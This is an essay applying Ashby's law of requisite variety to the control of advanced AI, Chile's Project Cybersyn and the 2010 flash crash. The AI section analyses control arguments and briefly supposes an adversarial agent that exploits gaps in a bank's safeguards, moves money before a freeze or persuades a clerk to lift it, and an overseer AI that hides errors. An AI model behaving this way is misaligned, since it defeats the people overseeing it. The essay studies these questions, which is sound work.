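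In the last chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby asked whether people might use their existing powers of regulation to form a regulator "of much more than human capacity" that could deal with the ills of a society too large for them to regulate directly. A page later he broke off, saying that these questions were "not matters for an Introduction".

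## The argument that people cannot control more capable AI

Ashby hoped that people might one day build a regulator of much more than human capacity. Some writers on AI safety draw on his work to argue that people could not control such a machine once they had it. With all its steps written out, the argument is:

1. An advanced AI system has more variety than the people who oversee it, because it can do more different things than they have responses.
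2. A regulator needs at least as much variety as whatever it regulates.
3. To control an AI system is to regulate it.
4. Therefore people cannot control an advanced AI system.

Versions of this argument circulate in online discussions of AI safety, usually without the intermediate steps. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) uses Ashby's work in a longer argument that nobody can fully control advanced AI. That argument concerns the hardest case, a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any person) that keeps improving itself.

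### Ashby's work in the case against control

Yampolskiy uses the example of a self-driving car to distinguish four kinds of control. Under explicit control, the car stops as soon as its passenger asks, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it waits until it reaches a safe place to stop. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger is asking because they need a restroom, and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for a request and takes the passenger to the gym, because exercise would do them good. Yampolskiy argues that none of the four guarantees both safety and control.

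The proof against explicit control is a paradox. If someone orders an AI to disobey, it can neither obey nor disobey without breaking the order. The paradox does not depend on variety or intelligence, since a perfectly loyal butler could not follow the order either. In Ashby's game, the goal-setter would be asking for a letter that does not appear in the table. Yampolskiy's argument against delegated control is that an adviser with the same values as people would be of little use to them, so a useful one must have different values. But people consult doctors who share their goals exactly, because the doctors know more about how to achieve them.

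Yampolskiy cites Ashby's work later, in a survey of impossibility results from several fields. He takes from Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem the claim that a regulator must model what it regulates, and adds that people cannot model a superintelligence. The theorem proves too little to support this limit on people. He applies the law of requisite variety mainly to the machine, arguing that a superintelligence would meet nearly endless possibilities in the real world and would have to create new knowledge to have enough variety to be safe.

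Yampolskiy also quotes Ashby's argument that a regulator that works from errors can never be perfect. Every thermostat has this flaw and still works well enough for a home, but Yampolskiy rejects partial safety where human survival is at stake. If the first serious error could cause human extinction, a regulator that learns from errors is no help, however many responses it has. This is a strong point, but it depends on how bad the worst outcome is and how quickly it would come, not on whether the AI has more variety than its overseers. Yampolskiy does allow that people could trade some capability for some control and still have a beneficial system with limited risk.

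### The repertoire and the threat

Much simpler machines already have more variety than their owners. A high-definition television has about two million pixels, each of which can show many colours, and it changes them dozens of times a second. Its owner has a remote control with perhaps forty buttons. The owner still controls the television well enough, because almost none of the differences between pictures need a response. They only need to act when, for example, the sound is too loud or the film is unsuitable for the children.

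People may therefore be able to control an advanced AI system that has far more variety than they do. Suppose that an AI agent at a bank can take about a million different actions (20 bits), and that 1,024 of these would endanger the bank's solvency. Only those 1,024 count as disturbances. If freezing the agent's account stops 1,000 of them and the other 24 each need their own countermeasure, the bank needs 26 responses (4.7 bits), including doing nothing. If each of the 1,024 needed its own countermeasure, the bank would need 1,025 (about 10 bits). Either way, the bank also needs a filter to pick out the dangerous actions, as the thousand officials did.

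It also matters whether the agent is working against the bank. Ashby's player D has no aims of its own. Suppose the bank has overlooked one of the 1,024 dangerous actions. An agent that makes mistakes at random will find this gap about once in a thousand dangerous actions, but an agent that is looking for it may use it every time. A capable opponent could also change the table, for example by moving the money before the freeze takes effect or by persuading a clerk to lift it. Ashby's proof assumes the table is fixed, so counting moves cannot show whether people could control an AI that tampers with their options. They still have good reason to worry about such an AI, and more reason the more capable it is.

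Some opponents of advanced AI apply the law to AI itself. They argue that no AI could keep its own effects harmless, because it could never track all of them in a world with far more states than it has. This argument has the same gap, since most side effects of any action harm nobody and the AI would need to track only the harmful ones. Whether the untracked effects would include deadly ones is a question about physics and engineering.

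### An AI with the same aims

In Ashby's terms, an AI system that shares people's goals and achieves them is part of the regulator rather than a disturbance, and its variety adds to theirs. Yampolskiy quotes a similar reply from the AI researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who argue that people, as the designers, decide the system's goals, and that more intelligence is no threat in a machine whose only goal is to help them. If this works, people are using the AI to regulate something else rather than regulating the AI itself.

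Shared aims do not remove every problem. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* gives the example of a chef and an assistant who both want a well-seasoned meal. Neither knows that the other adds salt, so they salt it twice.

Even a cooperative AI may need more guidance than people can give. Suppose it asks its overseers whenever it is unsure what they want, and they can answer 500 questions a day. If it grows to have 5,000 questions a day, it will have to guess the answers to nine in ten. But if the early answers also settle most of the later questions, the overseers can keep up as it grows. Whether they can depends on how well the AI generalises from their answers and how many hard questions their goals raise.

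### A regulator for the regulator

People who cannot keep up with one AI system could build or choose another to oversee it. Yampolskiy collects statements against controllability, including one that regulating AI may be impossible without better AI. Two-stage regulation weakens this objection, because if the second system can regulate the first, people's own lack of variety does not mean they have lost control.

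People must then know that the second system pursues their goal, and they cannot learn this from the law. Yampolskiy also quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who pointed out that an AI might itself face a control problem if it switched on a more powerful AI. A chain of overseers can still work if each overseer needs much less attention than the system it watches, as Ashby's air-conditioners had to need less attention than the rooms. But a light workload does not prove that the chain is working, because an overseer may also hide errors.

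### Control as setting and getting goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* shifts the question from whether people can control AI to whether they can still get what they want in a world that contains it. The paper defines control as the ability to "set and get goals", where the goals must be attainable and reliably achieved. Failing to travel faster than light is not a loss of control, because that goal is impossible, and the definition excludes the order to disobey for the same reason. Success must also depend on more than luck or waiting, so a lottery winner does not control the draw and humanity does not control the sunrise.

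An *entity* is whoever sets the goals, such as a person, a company, a government, or an AI that behaves as if it had goals. Its *system* is whatever it uses to achieve them. Control belongs to a particular entity at a particular level. A shepherd with a dog can control a flock without directing each sheep, and a delivery company that loses one truck can send the parcels in another. People can lose control without any AI gaining it if AI disrupts something they depend on.

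An entity must meet four conditions to be in control. The examples in the table come from the paper.

| Condition | A failure without AI | A failure involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| It can set goals and change them | A tourist stuck in traffic refuses to change route, misses the flight and loses the holiday | A company adopts AI-generated targets that drift away from its real priorities |
| Its control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening works | A bus company cuts routes using data from an app that few elderly passengers use | An eating-disorder charity's chatbot gives harmful advice |
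| It has requisite variety | A firefighter's hose does not reach the burning building | Courts receive more fake evidence than they can check |
| The goals of its parts are sufficiently aligned | One manager dismisses staff to cut costs while another hires to raise output | Air Canada's chatbot promises a discount that company policy does not allow |

### What a system can do and what it will do

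*Reframing AI Loss of Control* gives an example of how far intrinsic and effective variety can differ. In 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, so when an incident occurred outside those hours, Switzerland had to call on France and Italy. Its own aircraft and pilots were still part of its intrinsic variety but added nothing to its effective variety.

Timing limits effective variety too. A security guard who passes a door once every three minutes may leave an intruder two and a half minutes to force it. Giving the guard more equipment would not close this gap. Elections have a similar weakness, since voters change their opinions continuously but can replace a government only every few years.

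The paper lists several other ways in which variety can be insufficient. A commander may have enough troops, but in the wrong place. A storage company may have room for a shipment, but shelves that do not fit the boxes. A boiler may be too weak for a blizzard. A company that can easily answer one complaint may be unable to answer a thousand that arrive together.

Some of these are not shortages of variety in Ashby's sense. A weak boiler with a thousand settings has plenty of variety but too little heat, so it will fail in a blizzard, while a powerful one that can only switch on and off may keep the room warm. In a table of outcomes, the blizzard's row would have no acceptable letter in any of the weak boiler's thousand columns. The law applies more directly to the flood of complaints. If each complaint calls for one of four equally likely replies, choosing the reply takes two bits, so a thousand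 complaints take 2,000 bits, which the company has to supply before the deadline.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* also describes a trade-off between variety and alignment, which matters for two-stage regulation. Rules that keep a subordinate in line with its superior's goals often reduce what the subordinate can do. A delivery company that limits its drivers' discretion makes them more predictable but less able to cope with a closed road. Similarly, people who restrict an AI overseer to keep it obedient may remove responses they built it to have. Some rules remove more useful responses than others. A ban on leaving the planned route stops drivers from avoiding a closed road, while a ban on stealing parcels takes no useful option from an honest driver.

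### How AI changes the balance

AI can add to people's variety. The paper's examples include Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and tools that let people without training write software.

An AI assistant can also reduce people's variety. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes trials in which people worked on fractions with an AI assistant until the researchers withdrew it without warning. They then solved 57 per cent of the test problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 73 per cent. How much such a loss matters depends on whether people will have the assistant when they need it. Few people can still light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but matches more than make up for that. The loss matters more for people whose job is to take over when an AI system fails, because they need their own skill when the assistant is missing.

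The payments company Klarna lost variety in a different way. It reported in 2024 that an AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, doing the work of 700 agents. The assistant resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for people. Klarna reduced its workforce, but service got worse, especially in unusual cases. Its chief executive admitted that the cuts had gone too far, and the company began hiring again. The assistant answered common questions well, but Klarna had lost people who could deal with the rest, a loss that is easy to miss in an average over millions of conversations.

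But AI can also increase the variety that people have to deal with. Fake evidence is easy to produce and hard to check, which puts courts at a disadvantage. Scientific publishing has a similar problem with machine-written papers. One open-access archive now considers survey articles and position papers in computer science only after a journal or conference has reviewed and accepted them. This attenuation reduces the load on the archive's moderators by leaving the sorting to reviewers elsewhere, whose capacity is also limited.

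### Variety for humanity as a whole

At the scale of humanity, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* focuses on the risk of institutions becoming too alike. When many institutions work differently, a single shock rarely brings all of them down. But by late 2025 three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supplied an estimated 88 per cent of the language-model services that businesses build into their own software. If thousands of organisations hand decisions to a few similar models, they may all make the same mistakes, where people would have made different ones. Ashby's law supports this concern, for the same reason that a group of officials who can act only in unison has roughly the variety of a single official.

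The paper recommends obligations that grow with an AI company's importance to society, modeled on banking rules introduced after the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators sort the banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system into five groups, with stricter capital requirements for each higher group. They keep the top group empty to deter banks from growing into it. The paper also recommends support for new AI companies and measures such as data trusts, which would make it harder for established companies to lock in their lead.

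Bank capital is a buffer in Ashby's sense, but it is less clear what would serve the same purpose for AI. A large cash reserve at the company that supplies a model would not correct the model's mistakes in thousands of other firms. More competition would widen the range of AI systems, which would give society more ways to respond to a shock but also give regulators more kinds of behaviour to deal with.

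### Losing control to ordinary AI

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* concludes that people can lose control to AI far below superintelligence, and that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. Much of this follows from the paper's definition of control as achieving one's goals. By that definition, Air Canada lost some control when its chatbot promised the discount, and anyone who misses a train loses some too. This makes "loss of control" common, which the paper accepts. It recommends making losses recoverable, since nobody can prevent all of them.

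The law of requisite variety accounts for only part of the conclusion. It explains why courts struggle with large amounts of fake evidence and why Klarna's faster service left some customers without help. But more variety alone would not have prevented the charity's harmful chatbot or stopped the two managers from undoing each other's work, because those failures come from bad information and conflicting goals.

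The paper also considers an extreme scenario in which AI introduces more variety than any human system can handle, so that people can no longer pursue the goals they care about. This presents the conclusion of the impossibility argument as a possibility, but still without an estimate of how many of the new disturbances would threaten something people need. To estimate this, a government would have to start from a particular goal, such as a reliable food supply, and work out which actions by AI systems could interrupt it and which of those actions the government's existing responses would stop.

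## Chile's attempt to manage an economy with Project Cybersyn

Chile's government faced a problem of this kind in the early 1970s, in an economy where people made all the decisions. Salvador Allende, a socialist elected president in 1970, was nationalizing the country's main industries. By the end of 1971, the state had taken over the largest mining companies and 68 other firms. *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (2014), a Spanish translation of a 2006 article by the historian Eden Medina, describes how quickly the process became unmanageable. Workers sometimes seized factories on their own initiative, and fewer than a quarter of the firms taken over in the first year were on the government's original list. The state appointed managers called *interventors* to run the firms. The governing parties divided these posts equally among themselves, whether or not each party had enough competent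 people.

In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development corporation, Corfo, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to management. Beer came to Santiago in November, and within days he and a small Chilean team drew up the plan for what became Project Cybersyn, a system to help Corfo manage the nationalised firms.

### Less on the way up, more on the way down

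Beer built his theory of management on Ashby's law. In a 1968 book quoted on the web page *Beer’s ideas*, he wrote that a control system must be able to generate as much variety as the situation it controls. Taken literally, this popular wording would rule out managing anything large. Beer assumed that managers always have less variety than what they manage, and concluded that they must attenuate what comes up to them and amplify what goes down, so that a few decisions turn into many suitable actions.

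For example, the head of a chain of forty bakeries can order that no shop run out of bread before six o'clock. Each shop's manager then decides how much to bake, making the part of the selection that the order left open. If the head had to set forty separate quantities every morning, the order would be much longer and probably worse, because the head would not know that one of the towns was holding a school fair.

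Amplification works only if the people who receive an order are able and willing to fill in its details sensibly. In Chile, workers sometimes refused to listen to an interventor from a rival political party.

### From the factory to the operations room

Chile's national computer centre owned four mainframes and could spare the project time on only one. But the state telecommunications company had in storage 400 telex machines, which send typed messages over a network. A previous government had bought them in the 1960s and never installed them, according to Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, an extract from a later book. Beer's design used telex to connect the firms to the mainframe.

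Engineers first visited each factory, drew a flowchart of its production and picked about five variables to watch, such as its use of raw materials or energy. Another was the share of workers absent each day, which Beer used as a measure of "social unease". The engineers also set an acceptable range for each variable.

The firms then sent their figures to Santiago only once a day, although Beer had written of real-time control in his early reports. The team struggled to get managers to remember to send the figures even that often.

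On the mainframe, a program called Cyberstride compared the new figures with earlier ones. It estimated whether an unusual figure was a passing anomaly, the start of a trend or a lasting jump. It discarded normal figures and reported only significant changes.

A report of trouble went first to the firm's interventor, who had a fixed time to solve the problem in whatever way seemed best. If the time ran out, the alert passed to the committee for the firm's sector, such as textiles, and then to Corfo's general management. The hardest problems went to an operations room, where senior officials would sit in seven chairs surrounded by screens. They could also try out policies on a computer model of the economy.

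A hypothetical example illustrates how much work this could save. A hundred factories, each reporting five variables, together send 500 figures a day. If one figure in fifty is out of range, there are ten alerts a day. If each level solves nine out of ten problems in time, the sector committees together receive one problem a day, Corfo's management one every ten days, and the operations room one every hundred days.

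Beer called setting the time limits "designing freedom". A long limit gives a factory more independence, but if a steel mill stops delivering, ten other factories may be idle before anyone above the mill hears of it. The right limit therefore depends on how quickly a problem spreads to other factories.

Most of the attenuation happened before the computer received any data, when the engineers reduced a whole factory to about five numbers. A factory could keep its output steady while somebody sold half of that output on the black market. The numbers would all look normal, and no later filter could recover the missing information.

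### How much of it ever ran

| Component | Purpose | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Telex network | Carry figures and messages | The only part the government used regularly |
| Cyberstride | Report significant changes | Produced its first results in March 1972 |
| Economic simulator | Try out policies | Never left the experimental stage |
| Operations room | Let senior officials decide together | A prototype stood by the end of 1972 but never went into operation |

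By May 1973 the system included 26.7 per cent of the nationalised industries, which brought in half of the sector's revenue. This was more than a hundred firms, but Medina adds that they had joined only to some degree. According to some later accounts, the engineers had actually modelled and connected about twenty factories.

Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean engineers working on Cyberstride, described to Medina a daily practice that differed from the design. His office processed the firms' figures each day and sent the results directly to Corfo, without alerting the interventors or waiting for any time limit to pass. If his memory is right, the system lacked the step meant to protect the factories' independence and worked as a conventional, though unusually fast, central reporting system.

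### The truckers' strike

In October 1972 thousands of truck owners went on strike to bring the economy to a halt, and many shopkeepers, bank employees and professional associations joined them. Flores set up an emergency centre, and the government extended the telex network beyond industry. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day, or one every 43 seconds, which a roomful of people can read. Officials learned from the messages which roads were open, where the remaining trucks were and who needed fuel or raw materials. Gustavo Silva, then an energy official at Corfo, told Medina that the network had allowed the government to coordinate 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of a strike by 40,000 truckers.

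The government had 200 trucks to carry the loads of thousands, and better information could not make up the shortfall. It had to lower its standard, one of the options Ashby describes, and protect only the most essential deliveries. The network helped it choose each truck's load and route. Ordinary messages were more useful for this than Cyberstride's indicators, because a telex operator could report a blocked bridge even if no engineer had anticipated one.

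Medina concludes that the network helped the government survive the strike. Its contribution is hard to separate from other causes, because workers, students and neighbourhood groups also organised their own food distribution, and Allende brought three senior military officers into the cabinet.

When the truckers struck again in August 1973, the government used the network in the same way. It could still find out which trucks were available, but it could not prevent opponents from attacking them. By mid-August, 20 people had died. On 11 September the armed forces overthrew Allende, who died that day. They later dismantled the operations room.

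Medina's judgement is mixed. She credits parts of the system with helping the government deal with strikes and follow changes in production. After the first strike, Corfo used the network to compile a daily report from data a few days old, where officials had previously waited six months for statistics. But the engineers were modelling an economy that kept changing, and they had only some of the variables they needed. Production became less and less important relative to inflation, shortages, hoarding and political conflict. Flores came to a similar view while the project was still running. The publisher's summary of Medina (2011), *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, describes Cybersyn as "never completely implemented", so the project's history is better evidence about emergency communication than about Beer's full design.

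### Nested levels and separate scales

The full design followed Beer's *viable system model*, a scheme based on the human nervous system that he thought fitted every organisation able to survive. It has five parts, which Beer called systems. In a state firm, they were:

1. the plants, which do the work and are largely autonomous;
2. an information unit, which connects the plants with one another and with the management;
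3. an operations manager, who runs the firm from day to day;
4. a development department, which looks ahead and which most Chilean firms lacked;
5. the interventor and the board, who set the firm's general direction.

The model is nested, so a plant has the same five parts as the firm it belongs to. The firm is a working unit of its sector, and the sector is a unit of Corfo. Metaphorum's *Cybersyn* (2019), an account by practitioners of Beer's methods, describes autonomy at every level as the only way to deal with the variety of the environment, provided that the autonomous parts still work together.

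Ashby's law cannot determine how much autonomy is right, because it counts responses but not how many parts of an organisation must act together to produce them. Bar-Yam (2004), in *Multiscale variety in complex systems*, accounted for this with a multiscale law, which requires a regulator to have enough variety at each scale. A surplus at one scale does not make up for a shortage at another. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* gives examples from government. A school policy set entirely in the capital will fail if each town has different needs, and so will international trade policy if each town sets its own.

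Suppose that four towns each have a state flour mill, and that each town needs either 10 or 20 tonnes a week. There are 16 possible patterns of need, or four bits. The ministry must send every mill the same order, which can be 10, 12.5, 15, 17.5 or 20 tonnes. These five orders let it match every possible national total, from 40 to 80 tonnes, so an official who saw only the total would think that the ministry never made a mistake. But if two towns need 20 tonnes and two need 10, the ministry orders 15 from each mill. The total of 60 tonnes is correct, but two towns are each 5 tonnes short and the other two each have 5 tonnes too many. The ministry supplies every town correctly only when all four need the same amount, which happens in two of the 16 patterns.

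Letting the mills decide separately would solve this problem but could create another. The next table shows how many bits of variety the four mills have at each scale, where scale is the number of mills that act together. It assumes that each mill can produce only 10 or 20 tonnes, which gives it one bit.

| Scale | Four separate mills | Two pairs | All four as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
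| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column adds up to four. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* calls this the sum rule. The rule makes the trade-off between small and large scales exact, as long as the individual parts stay the same. Suppose a bad harvest sometimes forces all four mills to cut production at once. This requires one bit at every scale. By Ashby's count, the separate mills have more than enough variety, since they have four bits and need only one. But they have none at scales 2 to 4, so they fail the multiscale test. A response at the largest scale can be very simple, like a stock exchange's order to halt all trading.

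However, the mills do not necessarily need a ministry to act together. Two unconnected thermostats will both switch on if their rooms get cold at the same time. The multiscale law requires responses to be coordinated when the needs are, but it does not specify what coordinates them, which could be an order from above or a signal that everybody can see.

### Hayek's argument from dispersed knowledge

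The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that prices were such a signal. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he argued that no central body can hold all the knowledge an economy depends on. Much of it concerns temporary local circumstances, such as a machine idle on Thursdays or a truck returning half empty. People on the spot know these things, but statistics leave them out because totals combine different things as if they were the same. Prices let people benefit from what others know without anyone having to collect it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users everywhere use less, though few know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

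In multiscale terms, a price rise coordinates thousands of users while leaving each to decide how to save tin. The ministry's uniform order coordinated the mills but did not leave them that choice.

Beer could accept much of this. His design left a factory to solve its own problems and sent Santiago information only about those it could not solve. A cybernetician can add that a price is also an attenuator, and that it too drops differences people care about. The price of bread does not show whether the poorest families can afford it. Prices also work only if people are free and willing to respond to them. In October 1972, a higher price for transport was unlikely to win over truck owners who wanted to bring down the government.

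This answers the charge that Cybersyn needed an all-knowing centre, but part of Hayek's argument still stands. The engineers had to decide in advance which variables to watch, whereas a price can move for a reason nobody has listed. A buyer who offers more for tin has to pay more, while a manager can telex a flattering figure without consequence until somebody checks it. Cybersyn also measured production but not what people wanted. It could show that a mill was making less cloth than usual, but not that its customers would rather have had shoes. Chile does not allow a fair comparison of the two approaches, because most of Cybersyn never ran, and inflation and the black market made official prices poor guides too.

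### Regulating an economy that other people run

Allende wanted Cybersyn to be decentralised and open to workers' participation. When Beer explained the five systems to him and reached the fifth, which he had reserved for the president, Allende leaned back and said, "at last, the people". But the people had only a narrow channel for setting goals. A voter who chooses among three presidential candidates every six years supplies about 1.6 bits each time. A review of Beer's book *Designing Freedom* in shiftN's *Systems Library* quotes his complaint that an occasional vote "is not a big enough variety amplifier". In 1972 Beer proposed putting meters in a sample of homes so that people could signal approval or disapproval of political speeches on television. Nobody built this system, and the government would have learned little from one dial about what people disliked.

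In the factories, much depended on the people who were supposed to use the system. Beer wanted workers to help design the models of their own plants. The engineers had instructions to consult the workers but often dealt with the managers instead. One engineer wrote to Beer in April 1973 that he had not met a single manager who was really motivated by the project's central idea. At Mademsa, a maker of electrical equipment, the interventor supported Cybersyn, and workers used its production figures to argue for bonuses. When he left, the factory stopped work on the project, so its effective variety changed even though the technical possibilities were the same.

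People who run an economy can thus supply much of the regulation themselves, as the groups that distributed food in October 1972 did. They can also work against the regulator, as the truck owners did when they chose a disturbance that the government was badly equipped to handle. In the second strike, opponents attacked the trucks that the government mainly relied on to respond, and knowing where those trucks were was not enough to protect them.

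However, both sides worked at human speed. A factory manager usually needed days to change production, and strikers needed time to agree on what to do and to block a road. One report a day, or a message every 43 seconds in an emergency, was therefore frequent enough for officials to act in time.

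## The flash crash of 2010 and markets run by algorithms

Officials who supervise modern stock and futures markets have far less time. Programs place most orders and can react to one another within thousandths of a second, while people write the rules, look for abuse and decide what to change afterwards. Markets have worked this way since the 2000s, so they are probably the longest-running large case of machine-driven economic activity under human supervision.

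Traders call the market plunge of 6 May 2010 the flash crash. That afternoon, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell to almost 1,000 points below its previous close. More than half of that fall happened in five minutes, and prices recovered most of that sudden drop in the next fifteen.

### From 2:32 to 3:00 in the afternoon

Prices had been falling all day when Waddell & Reed, a US mutual fund company, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, and trades electronically at CME Group, a Chicago exchange company. The times below come from testimony by Schapiro (2010), then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a review by the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA (2020), and *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest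 and Laughlin, 2016).

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts to sell E-minis |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls by 3 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | CME's computers pause E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:47 | The Dow reaches its low, 9.16 per cent below the previous close |
| 2:55 | The E-mini is back at its price from before the crash |
| 3:00 | Most individual shares have largely recovered |

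The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together. Their joint report, released with the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), describes how the sale got out of control. The fund's program was set to aim for sales equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms that use programs to buy and sell contracts within seconds or minutes and aim to end up owning almost nothing. They soon wanted to sell too, and mostly sold to one another. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they traded about 140,000 contracts but reduced their combined holdings by only about 2,000. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although hardly anybody wanted to keep the contracts.

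Other traders spread the fall from Chicago to New York by buying cheap E-minis and selling the matching shares. Some shares then had no serious buyers left. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from about $40 to one cent and recovered within four minutes. The one-cent bids were "stub quotes", which some dealers had posted only because the rules required them to always quote a price.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that about two billion shares changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 98 per cent of them within 10 per cent of their 2:40 prices. After the close, the exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades made more than 60 per cent away from those prices. One rule settled all these cases, but somewhat unfairly, since an investor who had sold at half price got nothing back.

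### Five months for a report, and years of dispute

The regulators' staff published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash and the final report after 147 days. They blamed an unsettled market combined with the size of the fund's sale and the way it was carried out.

In 2015 US authorities charged another suspect, the London-based trader Navinder Singh Sarao. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. The CFTC (2015) alleged that his program put close to $200 million of selling pressure on the E-mini for more than two hours before the crash. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) records that he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders that day. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*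 (2020) reports that he avoided a long prison term by helping the government find other cheats, and that a judge sentenced him in 2020 to a year of home detention.

Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They examined every E-mini order, including those that never led to a trade, and found that orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices. Their results fit the joint report's explanation better. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell, so the crash did not require any program to malfunction or switch strategy.

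Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, point to the links between markets. Normally, if a share is cheaper on one exchange than on another, traders buy it on the first and sell it on the second, which keeps the prices together. Just before the crash these price gaps widened, and according to INSEAD Knowledge the shares whose gaps widened first were also the first to crash. A seller on one exchange could then reach only the buyers on that exchange.

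These explanations can all be partly true, and nobody can rerun the afternoon without the fund or without Sarao. The volume of messages probably did not cause the crash. Aldrich and colleagues compared 6 May 2010 with 9 August 2011, when CME's computers handled more messages than on any previous day. Traders were also nervous that day, and message traffic peaked even higher, but no similar crash followed.

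### A pause that needed no diagnosis

By 2:45:28 the E-mini had lost nearly 5 per cent in three and a half minutes. A CME safeguard called Stop Logic, which halts trading when incoming orders would push the price too far too quickly, then stopped the market for five seconds. Prices began to rise almost as soon as trading resumed.

Stop Logic could either let trading continue or halt it, so its variety was one bit. It had no information about the fund or Sarao. In one of Ashby's tables, the rows would include a clumsy sale, a spoofer, a mistyped order and a false news report, and the "pause" column would show "no trades for five seconds" in every row. Touchette and Lloyd described this as blind control. It works here because a market can easily go five seconds without trades, but it would not work in a hospital, where no single response could treat every patient.

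The safeguard also had to be fast, because high-frequency traders alone had been trading nearly 800 contracts a second. Choosing whether to press a stop button would have involved at most one bit, but an official would first have had to notice the fall, rule out a good reason for it and be willing to take the blame for a mistake. CME's staff had done that thinking in advance, when they chose the threshold.

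However, one bit cannot specify what an E-mini is worth. Traders supplied that part of the selection themselves, once they had time to see that prices were low and place buy orders. CME Group's *Velocity Logic*, which describes a newer version of the safeguard, says that customers can enter, change or cancel orders during the pause so that the market can find a proper price again. The pause thus depends on traders who want to buy. On 16 March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, a 15-minute halt stopped all US share trading shortly after the opening, but the S&P 500 still ended the day 12 per cent lower. Investors had a real reason to sell, which a pause could not remove.

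The pause may not have caused the recovery in 2010. CME Group believed that it helped, but CME was judging its own product. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that trade reports for a large fund tracking the S&P 500 arrived later and later during the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label these trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they distrusted the data, then returned when they could see from the labels that the reports were delayed. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary and add that the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient for the recovery.

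The pause also covered only the futures market. The New York Stock Exchange used its own brake to slow trading in several falling shares, but CME Group found that the orders went to other exchanges, some with fewer buyers. Procter & Gamble's shares reached their low more than a minute and a half after the E-mini resumed trading. Each exchange could stop its own trading, but no brake worked on all of them at once. By Bar-Yam's multiscale law, this is a shortage of variety at the largest scale, and better brakes on single exchanges would not have removed it.

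### The controls since 2010

The controls that US regulators and exchanges adopted after the crash fill much of this gap. Since 2013, a fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 has stopped share trading on every exchange for 15 minutes, unless it comes late in the day. A fall of 20 per cent stops trading until the next day. The Dow's 9.16 per cent drop in the crash was too small to trigger the older rule, which had a higher threshold. Futures trading stops as well. Under arrangements that CME filed with the CFTC, futures can reopen in the evening after a 20 per cent fall, but only within 5 per cent of their average price in the 30 seconds before the halt.

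Price bands apply to single shares. For most large companies, exchanges reject any trade more than 5 per cent above or below the average price of the last five minutes, with wider limits at certain times of day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses everywhere for five minutes. These rules would prevent a repeat of Accenture's fall from $40 to one cent in three minutes.

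Brokers must also run automatic checks that block orders before they reach an exchange if they exceed a customer's credit limit or look like typing errors. These checks would probably have let the sale of 75,000 E-minis through, because the fund could afford the trade and had placed the order deliberately.

| Control | Kind of regulation |
|---|---|
| Checks before an order reaches the exchange | Attenuation: fewer kinds of order reach the market |
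| Ban on stub quotes | Constraint: dealers must quote near the current price |
| Price bands | Constraint, plus an automated response if the price stays at the edge |
| Market-wide halt | Automated response |
| Pause in a single futures contract | Automated response |
| Consolidated audit trail | A record, which regulates nothing until somebody or something searches it |

FIA's *Best Practices for Exchange Volatility Control Mechanisms* (2023), a paper by the futures industry's trade association, lists obvious errors, large aggressive orders and feedback loops among the events whose effects these mechanisms should limit. These events have little in common except that they move prices quickly. The controls can work without identifying the cause because they regulate the speed and size of price changes, which a machine can easily measure. For the same reason, they don't stop frauds that cause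 no sharp price changes.

### Six hundred billion events a day

In 2010, regulators had to piece together the events of the crash from records held by separate sources in different formats. In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a consolidated audit trail, a database that tracks every order for shares and options from its origin to its execution or cancellation. The exchanges reported in July 2024 that it was complete.

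By then the database was much bigger than planned. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the 2016 plan assumed 14.6 trillion records a year, but it took in 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 610 billion per trading day. Options account for much of the activity. Dealers published about 8.8 billion option quotes on a typical day in early 2017 and 244 billion in March 2025.

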